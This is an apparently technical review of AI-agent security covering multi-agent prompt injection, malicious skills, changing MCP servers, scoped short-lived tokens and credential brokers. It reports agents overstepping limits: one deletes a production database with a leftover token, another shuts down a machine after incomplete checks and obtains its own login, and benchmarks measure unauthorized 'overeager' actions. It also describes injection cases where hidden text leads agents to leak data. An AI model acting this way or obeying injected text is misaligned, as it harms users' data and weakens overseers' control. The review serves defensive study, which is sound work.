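The few attacks that got through all exploited the boundary between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked the main agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The main agent got the data from a database agent and put the summary into its instruction to a messaging agent. Although every agent was running CaMeL correctly, the messaging agent's planner treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, including text an attacker had hidden in the database, and the agent emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.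 Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted tool, because some request will always make one agent pass a tool's result to another as an instruction.

The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels and hides the data from the receiving agent's planner. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it. It lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

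A fixed plan is harder to write for an agent that operates a graphical screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adds branches to the plan so that the agent can recover when a step fails. The added branches also give an attacker more ways to steer the agent into the wrong one, and the paper tests defences against such attacks.

### Malicious skills

A skill often includes both instructions and scripts, so it can attack through text and through code. The worst known case is the ClawHavoc campaign, in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole API keys (the keys programs use to log in to online services), cryptocurrency wallets and browser credentials. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the campaign as a case study.

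Estimates of how common unsafe skills are vary widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites an audit of 31,132 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, but a vulnerability may be an honest mistake. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious skills. They collected 98,380 skills in January 2026, flagged 4,287 as suspicious, ran those in containers with fake credentials, and reviewed by hand the ones that misbehaved. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about 0.16% of the total. This is probably an undercount, since they did not run the other 94,093. One actor was responsible for 54.1% of the confirmed cases, and the registries removed all 157 after Liu and colleagues reported them.

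Those 157 skills tended either to steal credentials with code or to manipulate the agent with written instructions. A skill that did one was less likely to do the other, so a firm that isolates only code, or only text, leaves itself open to attackers who use the other.

Code seems to be the larger problem on ClawHub, a public marketplace for skills. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from it and found mostly conventional malware from a few large campaigns. Of these skills, 86.3% offered a harmless-looking task but first required the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Such totals can count the same attack more than once. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 highly malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but it counted each copy that attackers had republished under a new name.

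A benign skill can also be dangerous if something else hijacks the agent while the skill is in use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of 6,309 listings from two marketplaces in July and August 2026. About one in twenty looked suspicious or malicious. Far more contained evidence of powerful capabilities: 50% could run shell commands, 35% could read files, 31% could use the network and 13% could access credentials. These figures are rough because a language model inferred most of them from the files and the sample left out the most popular skills.

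Skills have a permissions field, but unlike AgentBound's manifest, it lists tools that the agent may use without asking, and in at least one major agent every other tool remains available. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header had the field filled in, and 59% of those 770 listed less than the skill could do. Pandey and colleagues conclude that marketplaces need to examine a skill's contents instead of relying on what its author declares.

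A skill's text is harder to isolate than a PDF's. The harness can reduce a PDF invoice to an amount and a date, but a skill is useful only if the model follows its instructions. It is safer to limit the tools and files available in any session that loads the skill.

### Tools that change after approval

A tool server that was safe when the user approved it can later turn hostile, which is called a rug pull. Whether the user can prevent this depends partly on where the server runs. Anthropic points out that a user can read a local server's code and pin its version, which means refusing any other version until someone has reviewed it. The operator of a remote server can change its behavior at any time without touching the user's machine. Anthropic continually reviews the servers in its own directory. It advises treating all others as untrusted and testing them on fake data first.

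*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 that had published more than one version, 51.1% changed their description, software packages or network address between versions, and 40.6% changed something while keeping every identifier the same. The study also found 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name, and MCP does not notify users who have already installed them.

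Kraishan thinks that most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so changes to them would not appear in its data. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day, so a review at installation can be out of date within a day. Kraishan recommends that the registry record versions of tool definitions and that the user's software ask for consent again when a server moves. AgentBound limits a server to the permissions the user gave it, even if the server later becomes malicious, and it blocked a rug pull in its tests.

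Deliberate attacks may be less common among MCP servers than careless engineering. Kraishan scanned the code of 14,353 servers and found no plainly worded hidden instructions in tool descriptions, although the scanner could not have detected disguised ones. The most common serious problem was accepting network connections without proper authentication.

An earlier study by Hasan and colleagues examined 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Exposed credentials were the most common kind, according to *AgentBound*. Kraishan's comparable figure for serious flaws is about 7.6%, but the similarity may be a coincidence. The figure was 11.1% before correction for false alarms, and only seven of the 42 suspected command injections that Kraishan checked by hand were real. Differences between published rates may therefore reflect differences between scanners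 as much as differences between servers. A server's popularity was only a weak sign of its safety.

### Why code review misses hostile text

Pinning and code review help against malicious code, but they do little about the data that harmless code brings in. A GitHub connector may pass every malware check and still load a README file containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Code review won't catch this because the connector is working correctly. The file can also change every hour without any change to the connector's version.

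Anthropic routes tool calls in Claude Code and Cowork through proxies that can inspect results before they enter the model's context. A small, fast model can do the inspection. Inspection adds delay and will miss some attacks, but Anthropic prefers it to looking for attacks afterwards, because a successful theft appears in the logs only as an authorized tool call.

### Project settings that ran before the user agreed

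A project folder can also act as an extension if the agent reads configuration from it. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run before the user answered. In the most direct case, a developer copied a stranger's project to review a proposed change. The project's settings file defined a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read the settings at startup, so the attacker's hook ran before the trust question appeared.

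Rashidi used the US government's vulnerability database to confirm two flaws of this kind. One, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, affected versions before 1.0.111 and let a project run its own code. The other, rated 7.5, could leak data, including the user's Anthropic API keys, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

In each case, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it does not read or run a project's settings until the user accepts the folder. This does not make it easier to decide whether to accept, and someone who accepts a hostile project without checking its settings is still exposed to them. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project and loading its configuration with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

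### Splitting a broad tool into narrow ones

An over-scoped tool call uses a tool that can do or reach more than the task requires. Even if the call is harmless, an attacker who influences the next one can use the tool's full range.

Suppose the firm's accounts database has 30 tables, and the invoice assistant's database tool accepts any command. The tool can read, add, change and delete records in every table, which makes 120 combinations of table and operation. Paying an invoice needs only three: reading purchase orders, reading approved payees and adding a line to the payment log. The firm could replace the broad tool with one that looks up an order by its number, one that looks up a payee by name and one that records a payment. A hijacked agent would then have no tool that could read the payroll table or delete the ledger.

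The payment tool can also be narrower. It could accept an invoice number and an amount instead of an account number, look up the supplier's account in the list of approved payees, and refuse any amount that exceeds a cap or differs from the purchase order. A false account number in the PDF would then have no effect, which neither separate contexts nor separate containers could achieve. The four routes to the tools' write actions would stay open, but those actions would be few and limited.

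Narrow tools take work to write and maintain, and they make the agent less flexible because the assistant can no longer answer an unexpected question about last year's spending. They can also be unsafe together, for example if one reads contracts and another sends email to any address. The new order-lookup tool may still log in to the database with a key that permits all 120 combinations. A flaw in its code, like the database injection that AgentBound could not stop, might again give an attacker all of them.

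## What do short-lived, narrow tokens limit?

The invoice assistant's order-lookup tool has a narrow function, but it may still log in with a key to the whole accounts database. The firm can reduce the damage from a theft by replacing that key with an access token, a credential that a server issues for a limited purpose and usually a limited time.

### Four properties of a token

A token's expiry time limits how long a leaked copy stays useful. This matters for agents because they leave copies of secrets in logs, session histories and memory. A 15-minute token found in last week's log no longer works. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, points out that expiry also helps where revocation (cancelling a token early) is slow or services enforce it inconsistently.

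A token's scope is the set of operations and resources it permits, so it limits what a thief or a hijacked agent can do. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which a hostile issue in a public GitHub project led an agent to read the user's private projects and publish their contents. One token covered every project the user could access. A token limited to the public project would not have given the agent access to the private ones.

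A token's audience is the service that should accept it. If the accounts database also accepts the token that the assistant sends to the bank add-on's server, a malicious operator of that server can use the token to log in to the database as the assistant. The resource indicators standard (RFC 8707) lets a program name the intended service when it requests a token, so the issuer can restrict the token to that service. The restriction works only if every service checks the audience and rejects tokens meant for other services.

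Binding ties a token to a cryptographic key that only the rightful program should hold. Under DPoP (RFC 9449), the standard for proof of possession, the program uses its private key to sign a proof for each request, and a stolen token is useless without that key. According to Ganesan, the Shai-Hulud worm of 2025 and 2026 stole the tokens that developers use to publish software packages and put copies of itself into packages its victims maintained. Those tokens worked from any machine, so binding might have slowed the worm. Binding does not help if malicious code can use the key where it is stored, or if the agent is hijacked and signs harmful requests.

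### Ninety days or fifteen minutes?

If the firm replaces its database key every 90 days, a stolen key works for up to 129,600 minutes. That is 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token, a ratio GitGuardian also gives. If the theft happens at a random time, the thief has on average 45 days to use the key, or seven and a half minutes to use the token.

Scope changes the picture. Of the 120 combinations of table and operation in the accounts database, the order lookup needs only one:

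| Credential | Longest time a thief can use it | Combinations it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 90-day key, whole database | 129,600 minutes | 120 |
| 15-minute token, whole database | 15 minutes | 120 |
| 90-day key, order lookup only | 129,600 minutes | 1 |
| 15-minute token, order lookup only | 15 minutes | 1 |

All four credentials work if the thief acts within ten seconds. Either of the first two lets the thief empty every table, but the other two only allow reading purchase orders. An automated attack could plausibly be that fast. GitGuardian notes that some intruders have moved from the first system they entered to another in under a minute.

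A short lifetime also does little against a hijacked agent, because the attacker doesn't have to steal the token. The harness keeps renewing it while the session runs, and the agent can misuse each new one.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab). By that account, nobody told the agent to delete a database. While trying to fix something unrelated, it decided that a deletion would help and found a long-lived Railway token on the user's machine. Railway's systems accepted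 the token and deleted the storage volume immediately.

The token gave access to everything in the account. Crane says it was created only to add and remove web domains, and that Railway offered no way to limit a token to those actions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed for a single workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest token. The two accounts seem compatible, because the narrower tokens limit where a token works, and the only option Abdelwahab describes as having granular permissions is a login for third-party apps. A token for the right project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

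Either a shorter token lifetime or a narrower scope would probably have prevented the deletion. The agent used a leftover credential that nobody had issued for its task. A 15-minute token would have expired long before then, and a token limited to web domains could not have deleted a volume.

Railway recovered all the data. It also changed its API so that deletions made through it can be undone for 48 hours, as dashboard deletions already could. This protects customers even when a token is valid and too broad. Railway is also reassessing its token permissions, according to Tom's Hardware. For agents, Railway now recommends its MCP server. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, and the tokens are short-lived and never stored on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because an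 agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target.

### How does a task get a narrow token?

Many such tokens come from OAuth, a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and the service that holds the data checks them. For the invoice assistant's order lookup, the process could run as follows:

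1. The harness proves which program it is. With workload identity, the platform that runs the program vouches for it, so the program needs no stored password. The clerk logs in separately through the firm's identity provider, the system that handles employees' logins.
2. The harness sends both proofs to the authorization server and requests a token for reading purchase orders in the accounts service. This step is called token exchange (RFC 8693), because the program trades one token for another. The request can identify a subject, on whose behalf the program acts (the clerk), and an actor (the assistant).
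3. The authorization server checks the firm's policy. It then issues a 15-minute token for that scope and audience, bound to the harness's key if both sides support binding.
4. The lookup tool sends the token with its request, and the accounts service checks all four properties before it answers.
5. The token expires, or the firm revokes it sooner. A later task has to request a new one.

Several systems can provide the first proof. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, lists SPIFFE, a framework that gives running programs cryptographic identities.

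Token exchange doesn't narrow access by itself. If the model chooses the scope and the authorization server grants whatever it requests, a hijacked agent can request a broader scope, so the firm's policy has to set the limit.

### What the MCP rules require

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the July 2026 rules for tool servers that agents reach over the web. When the agent's software first contacts a server without a token, the server refuses the request and replies with where to get a token and, ideally, which scopes the request needs. The software must name the server it intends to use when it asks for the token. After the user approves access in a browser, the software attaches the token to every request, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server.

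A server must also never forward the token it receives to another service, a practice called token passthrough. If the bank add-on forwarded the clerk's token to the bank, the token would have to work at both places. Anyone who stole it from the add-on could then use it directly at the bank, because the bank's audience check would accept it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires the add-on to use a separate token from the bank's own authorization server.

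According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the July revision also requires the agent's software to check which authorization server sent a response whenever the response identifies it. Without this check, a hostile server could get the software to send it a code or token issued by an honest one.

Under these rules, authorization is optional, and short token lifetimes are recommended but not required. Local servers are supposed to take credentials from their environment, where other tools in the same container may be able to read them. The standards behind the rules include bearer tokens but not proof of possession, which Ganesan treats as an extension. Many servers don't use OAuth at all. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

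The rules also let an agent start with little access and ask for more. If a request needs a scope that the token lacks, the server can list the missing scopes, and the agent's software can ask for a broader token. But the software is supposed to request its earlier scopes along with the new ones, to keep permissions it may need again. If the invoice assistant needs to change a supplier's address just once, it may keep that permission for the rest of the session.

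### Permissions that outlast a subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and proposes PORTICO, which sits between the model and the tools and follows a contract written for each task. The contract lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission.

In one example, an agent is adding a timeout setting to a program and needs to edit a second file. It requests access, and PORTICO checks the contract and issues a handle that works only for that file and during that subtask. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handle from the options the model receives and rejects attempts to reuse it. The model cannot extend a permission by writing that it needs more time, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test it launched itself.

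PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had closed. It also blocked all six attempts in tests where a model received hostile instructions to reuse an old permission for a file change, a change to version-control data or a network connection. The same system without revocation allowed all 16. Since revocation was the only difference between the two systems, these results mainly confirm that PORTICO works as designed. They don't measure how often agents misuse leftover permissions in practice.

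The results on task completion are more informative. On coding tasks that often required extra access, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 of 185 with a fixed list of allowed tools. When agents could not request more than their initial permissions, they completed 21% of runs. In a supplementary test on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts had ended permissions too early, and some agents did not request access again. Someone also has to write the contracts, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how much work that takes.

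The firm could get part of this protection by issuing a separate token for each step of an invoice payment. But a token's expiry time is only a guess at when the step will end, whereas PORTICO waits for an event that marks the end.

### When nobody states the limits

PORTICO's contract puts the limits of a task into software. Users more often put them in the prompt or leave them out. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters. It calls an action overeager if an agent takes it during a harmless task without the user's authorization. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete the only copy of the production credentials.

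Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks in two versions, which were identical except for a passage stating what the user had authorized. The table shows how often the agent did something overeager:

| Model running in Claude Code | Authorized scope stated | Scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The rise from 0% to 17.1% probably overstates the usual effect, because Qu and colleagues selected these tasks by hand. When they also varied the wording, files and distractions across a larger set, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell to 2.6 percentage points. The choice of harness made a bigger difference. On 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which is more likely to prompt the user before continuing. The benchmark turned off approval checks, so the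 27.7% figure does not describe Claude Code with those checks on.

A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behavior in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. It adapts its scenarios to provoke this behavior, so that rate doesn't predict how often it would occur in ordinary work either.

A token's scope applies whether or not the prompt mentions any limits, but it only helps at services that check tokens. The credentials in the folder example were in a local file, which only a file boundary could protect. Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in the review addressed harmless-looking actions that nobody had requested. That seems a little unfair to PORTICO, one of those papers, because its contract blocks unlisted resources regardless of why the agent tries to access them.

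### A permitted action at the wrong time

Short-lived, narrow tokens don't prevent mistakes that fall within the access an agent needs. The Azure SRE Agent shut down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks, and it was authorized to do so. A token that allowed only that operation on that machine for one minute would still have permitted the shutdown. Microsoft also found that the agent had used a path the approval policy did not cover.

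Microsoft is now building a check that runs outside the agent's reasoning and scores each proposed action by the operation, the target and the evidence for it. A low-risk action with current evidence can go ahead, while one with missing evidence must wait for a person. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of its design. More simply, the authorization server could issue the shutdown token only after other software had recorded all five checks.

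### Should an agent have its own identity?

An agent can act as its user or have its own identity. If the invoice assistant logs in as the clerk, it cannot exceed her permissions, and the firm has no extra accounts to manage. But it gets all her access unless someone restricts it, and everything it does appears under her name in the bank's records.

If the assistant has its own identity, the firm can give it fewer permissions than the clerk has and shut it off without locking her out. The assistant can also work when she is away. But it may become a confused deputy for a trainee who has fewer permissions than it does.

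Delegation combines the two. A token that names both the clerk and the assistant lets a service record who did what for whom, and allow only actions that both are permitted to take. Ganesan proposes adding a statement, signed with the clerk's passkey, that limits the allowed services and actions and sets an expiry date. If the assistant passed work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's permissions could only be narrower. Ganesan has not yet built a full version of this design.

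NIST is interested in delegation but has not yet told firms how to handle it. Booth and colleagues want access systems to distinguish agents from people and to link agents to specific users, so that someone remains accountable. They outline a planned project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Their questions for readers include how to apply least privilege when an agent's needs are hard to predict, and whether an agent's identity should last or exist only for one task. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that Booth and colleagues' paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) has published a summary of the responses and is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

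*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards for workload identity and OAuth to agents instead of inventing new ones. It is a proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The March version gave each agent exactly one identifier and called static keys an "antipattern", a common practice to avoid, according to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. An IETF working group has since adopted the proposal and replaced it with its own draft, which is not yet a standard. An identifier also doesn't settle whose permissions should apply to a particular request.

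Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a product that uses both kinds of identity. Each agent has its own identity, and the owner chooses which groups of cloud resources it can reach and whether it can change them or only read them. If the agent lacks permission for an action, it can ask an administrator to lend theirs for that one operation. Ordinary users cannot lend their permissions.

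This keeps an agent's standing access low, but the owner can only remove a whole group of resources from the agent, not an individual permission. Every agent also gets a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across the subscription, the account-level container for a customer's resources. A hijacked agent might use that role to hide a problem.

### What do short lifetimes cost?

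A token may expire mid-task. GitGuardian warns that a failed renewal can leave partly written data or cause an agent to repeat an action. Suppose the invoice assistant pays a supplier and its token expires before it can record the payment. When it retries the task, it may pay twice, unless the payment service refuses a second payment for the same invoice. The agent may also look for a workaround, as Microsoft's agent did when it renewed its own GitHub login.

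GitGuardian suggests token lifetimes of 5 to 15 minutes for agents working directly with a user and 15 to 60 minutes for routine background work. For jobs that take hours, it recommends separate tokens for each stage, though some of these tokens may need to last one to six hours. These figures are rules of thumb and don't come from tests.

The harness can avoid many interruptions by using a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that it exchanges for new access tokens. But anyone who steals the refresh token can also get new access tokens, which defeats the purpose of making them short-lived. The Model Context Protocol therefore requires authorization servers to keep replacing the refresh tokens of public clients. These are programs that cannot reliably keep a secret, such as an app on a user's laptop.

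Short-lived tokens also require more infrastructure. Agents cannot renew their access if the authorization server fails, and small differences between computers' clocks can make a valid token look expired. Developers need the same systems when they test an agent on their own machines. GitGuardian thinks this extra work explains why static keys remain common.

Some outside services offer only static keys. If the firm's bank issues one permanent key for the whole account, the firm cannot make that key narrower. It could put a small payment service between the assistant and the bank, give the key only to that service, and have the service accept the firm's own short-lived tokens. The assistant would then have narrow access, but the firm would still have to protect the broad key.

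## How can an agent use a secret without seeing it?

The invoice assistant can pay suppliers without holding the bank's permanent key if a separate payment service keeps the key. Firms can handle most of an agent's secrets in a similar way. The agent requests an action, and software outside its sandbox supplies the password or token. The agent then has no secret to leak, although it can still misuse the access the secret grants.

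### Where can a secret end up?

Suppose the firm takes the easiest route instead and saves the database key in a settings file, which the harness loads at the start of each session. From there, the key can spread:

| Place | How the key gets there | Who or what can then read it |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | An employee saves it during set-up | Any program running under the same account |
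| Environment variables | The harness loads it from the file | Every program the agent starts |
| Command output | A program prints its settings or a detailed error | The harness |
| Context | The harness adds the output to it | The model, which may repeat the key in a reply or a tool call |
| Logs | The harness records messages and tool calls | Administrators and monitoring software |
| Memory | The agent saves a note that includes the key | Later sessions |
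| Model provider's records | The harness sends the context to the provider | The provider, for as long as it keeps requests |

An ordinary web application can also leave a password in its files, environment and logs, but it doesn't normally send its error messages to a model and act on the reply. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, point out that an agent's copies of a secret end up in systems built to store and retrieve text. Replacing a leaked key is therefore safer than trying to delete every copy.

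### How often do agents leak secrets?

The most detailed measurement comes from *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which took a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226. The team used keyword searches and code analysis to narrow the sample to 3,156 candidates, then ran these in Claude Code with fake credentials, both on ordinary tasks and with hostile text in the material the skills read. They reviewed the results by hand and confirmed that 520 skills (3.1% of the sample) exposed credentials. Of these, 437 were carelessly written and 83 were malicious.

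Of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills, 1,007 came from developers printing a token to check that a login worked, then forgetting to remove the line. When a skill prints a token, the harness adds it to the context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and its refresh token.

Some developers had also written credentials directly into their skills. Most removed them after Chen and colleagues reported the problem, but the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects.

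GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to a project) during 2025, 34% more than the year before. MCP configuration files contained 24,008 different secrets, and GitGuardian confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. The number of usable secrets is probably between those two figures, because some of the 24,008 may be dummy values and GitGuardian can't test some kinds of real key. It partly blames official set-up guides, which often show keys written directly in the file.

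GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of commits that developers made with Claude Code in 2025, against 1.5% of all public commits. But the rate for Claude Code fell from 31 secrets per thousand commits in August to 13 in December, about the same as for people working without it.

Published code shows little about what happens while an agent runs. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent logs and found strings resembling credentials in 16 of 45 sessions. Of the 1,326 records that contained them, only 44 were the developer's prompts. In the rest, agents had repeated the strings in messages and tool calls. Many of the strings may not have been real secrets, but 208 records matched a known token format with high confidence, and these contained five different tokens.

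Production systems can also leave credentials exposed. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 API keys in a file that its shell loaded at startup, and another kept all its credentials in a file that every program on the machine could read.

None of these figures measures how often working agents leak secrets. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that scanners search stored files, while an agent can leak a secret in output that nobody saves. It also finds a lack of benchmarks that measure leaks under realistic conditions.

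### Four ways to supply a secret

The methods differ mainly in who can read the secret and for how long:

| Method | Who can read the secret | When |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable for the session | Every program the agent starts, and the model if one prints it | Throughout the session |
| Environment variable for one command | That command and any program it starts, and the model if one prints it | While the command runs |
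| Credential proxy | The proxy, and the service that receives the request | The proxy at any time, the service during a request |
| Broker | The broker, and the service it contacts | The broker at any time, the service during an action |

Keeping a secret in an environment variable for the whole session is convenient because most existing tools already look there, but it is also the easiest place to steal it from. Microsoft cites a recent public disclosure in which an attacker got a coding agent to read its own environment, where it found a live API key.

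Supplying a secret to one command at a time shortens its exposure. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness that removes every variable whose name suggests a secret from each command's environment. If a tool needs a token, someone has to approve giving it one. The approved command can still read the token, as can any package it loads, and the harness may miss a secret whose variable name doesn't suggest one. The paper recommends setting a dummy variable for each kind of name and checking that commands cannot read it.

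Hiding variables doesn't protect secrets stored in files, and many projects keep secrets in files that their own programs need to run. If the harness blocks access to those files, some ordinary work stops, but if it allows access, injected text can lead the agent to read them.

A credential proxy keeps the secret outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests. The sandbox holds only a placeholder, a made-up string that programs send as if it were the secret. The proxy intercepts the request, checks which service it is going to and replaces the placeholder with the secret. It has to decrypt web traffic to do this, so it can read everything the agent sends to that service. Maiti's design puts such a proxy in a separate container beside each agent. An attacker who hijacks the agent can send requests through the proxy but can't steal the secrets.

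A broker performs the whole action. The agent might ask it to look up a purchase order by number. The broker writes the request, sends it with the real credential and returns the result. The firm's order-lookup tool is a broker if it runs outside the sandbox and keeps the database key there. Existing programs can often use a proxy unchanged, whereas developers have to write each of a broker's actions. In return, the agent can do only what those actions allow.

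Proxies and brokers fail if the agent can get the same secret elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that checks tool calls, but an agent with its own shell or file tools may be able to bypass it. The strongest of the paper's three remedies is to keep secrets only on the gateway, so tools that bypass it have no credentials.

### One code push through Microsoft's design

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent uses a credential proxy with unusually narrow placeholders, which Microsoft calls handles. Suppose the agent has corrected a settings file and needs to push the change, meaning upload it, to one branch of a project on GitHub:

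1. The agent runs the ordinary Git program in its microVM, and Git asks for a login in its usual way.
2. Git receives a handle instead of a token. The handle is useless anywhere except at the proxy.
3. Git sends the push with the handle, and the request goes to the proxy outside the microVM.
4. The proxy checks that the tool call is still active, that the request is for the approved project, that it does nothing except push to the approved branch, and that nothing has used the handle before.
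5. If every check passes, the proxy adds a short-lived token and forwards the request to GitHub. According to Microsoft's *Security Overview*, a separate identity service supplies a token for each tool call.
6. GitHub accepts the push. The handle stops working, and the system discards the token when the tool call ends.

If the handle ends up in a log, it no longer works by the time anyone reads it. The destination check also matters because many customers share GitHub's address. *Aegis OS* (2026) warns that if a proxy ties a token only to that address, an agent can still use the token to publish private code on a public page of the same site. Microsoft's proxy would refuse that request because the handle works for only one project.

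Such precise checks take work because someone has to program the proxy to parse each service's request format. Unless it can parse GitHub's, for example, it can't distinguish a push to one branch from a change to the project's settings. Microsoft describes the design in some detail but gives no test results.

The handles also address the earlier incident in which the agent's GitHub token expired and it obtained its own login. That login replaced a credential the harness managed, and nobody was managing the new one. In the new design, services outside the microVM issue and renew all credentials, and the agent can't read the code that does this.

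### Docker, Cowork, CapSeal and CB4A

Other designs that keep an agent's main credentials out of its reach differ in what they give it instead:

| Design | What the agent receives | What limits its use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | A placeholder | The service's web domains | Product |
| Claude Cowork | A real token for one session | Reduced permissions, and revocation separate from the user's login | Product |
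| CapSeal | A handle for one kind of action | The destination, the form of the request, an expiry time and a number of uses | Research prototype |
| CB4A, in its recommended form | A real token that lasts seconds or minutes | The token's scope, lifetime and binding to a key | Individual proposal |

Docker's proxy runs on the user's machine. According to Docker's *Credentials*, the proxy takes keys from the operating system's keychain, an encrypted password store, and writes them into the login header of requests to the matching service. It limits the use of a key mainly by domain, so it doesn't prevent the kind of misuse that *Aegis OS* describes. The proxy can also take keys from variables in the user's shell, but Docker advises against this because other programs running under the same account can read them.

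Some services expect a key in the body of a request instead of its header. For these, Docker has an experimental option that replaces the placeholder with the real key wherever it appears in a request to the chosen domain. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in microVMs, fills in the real value only in one agreed header and blocks the placeholder everywhere else in the traffic it reads. This keeps the secret out of parts of a request that a service might store or display, but it means Tracekit Box doesn't work with services that need the key in the body.

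Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and gives its virtual machine a token with reduced permissions for each session. Code inside the machine can therefore read a real token, unlike in Docker's design. Anthropic can revoke the token without logging the user out, which limits what someone who steals it can do.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that hides the credential from the agent and also limits how the agent can use it. The broker issues a handle for a stated purpose, such as sending one type of request to one address. When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the session, the expiry time, the number of uses and the structure of the request before it adds the credential. Each message includes a sequence number and a random value, which prevent anyone from resending a valid request they have recorded.

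CapSeal differs most clearly from Docker in how it handles SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines. Docker lets programs in the sandbox have the host sign SSH logins, so they can use the private key but not copy it. Jin and colleagues consider this too open because the signing service can approve more than the task needs. CapSeal runs the remote command itself, after checking the server's identity and comparing the command with an approved template. Existing programs that rely on an arrangement like Docker's would have to change.

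In the CapSeal paper's tests, when a prompt asked for an API key, two comparison systems that gave the agent direct access to the key leaked it in every trial, and CapSeal never did. This mostly confirms that an agent can't reveal a key it doesn't have. None of the systems, including CapSeal, leaked an SSH key.

In the misuse test, none of the three systems allowed a request outside the permitted scope, so the results don't show whether CapSeal's detailed checks prevent anything. All three completed every legitimate task. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, measured on local servers with no model involved.

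CB4A is a proposal for a common design. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, submitted it to the IETF as an individual in March, not through a working group, and the draft was due to expire on 30 September. It describes three arrangements:

- A proxy adds the real credential, and the agent never holds one.
- The broker uses the real credential to obtain a short-lived token, which it gives to the agent.
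- The broker gives the agent the permanent credential and schedules its cancellation.

Hartman recommends the short-lived token because the agent can then contact the service directly, without a proxy that adds delay and may become a bottleneck. But the agent holds a real secret until the token expires. CB4A binds the token to a private key so that a thief needs both. According to the threat model in the copy of the draft hosted by the IETF (2026), stealing both together defeats this protection.

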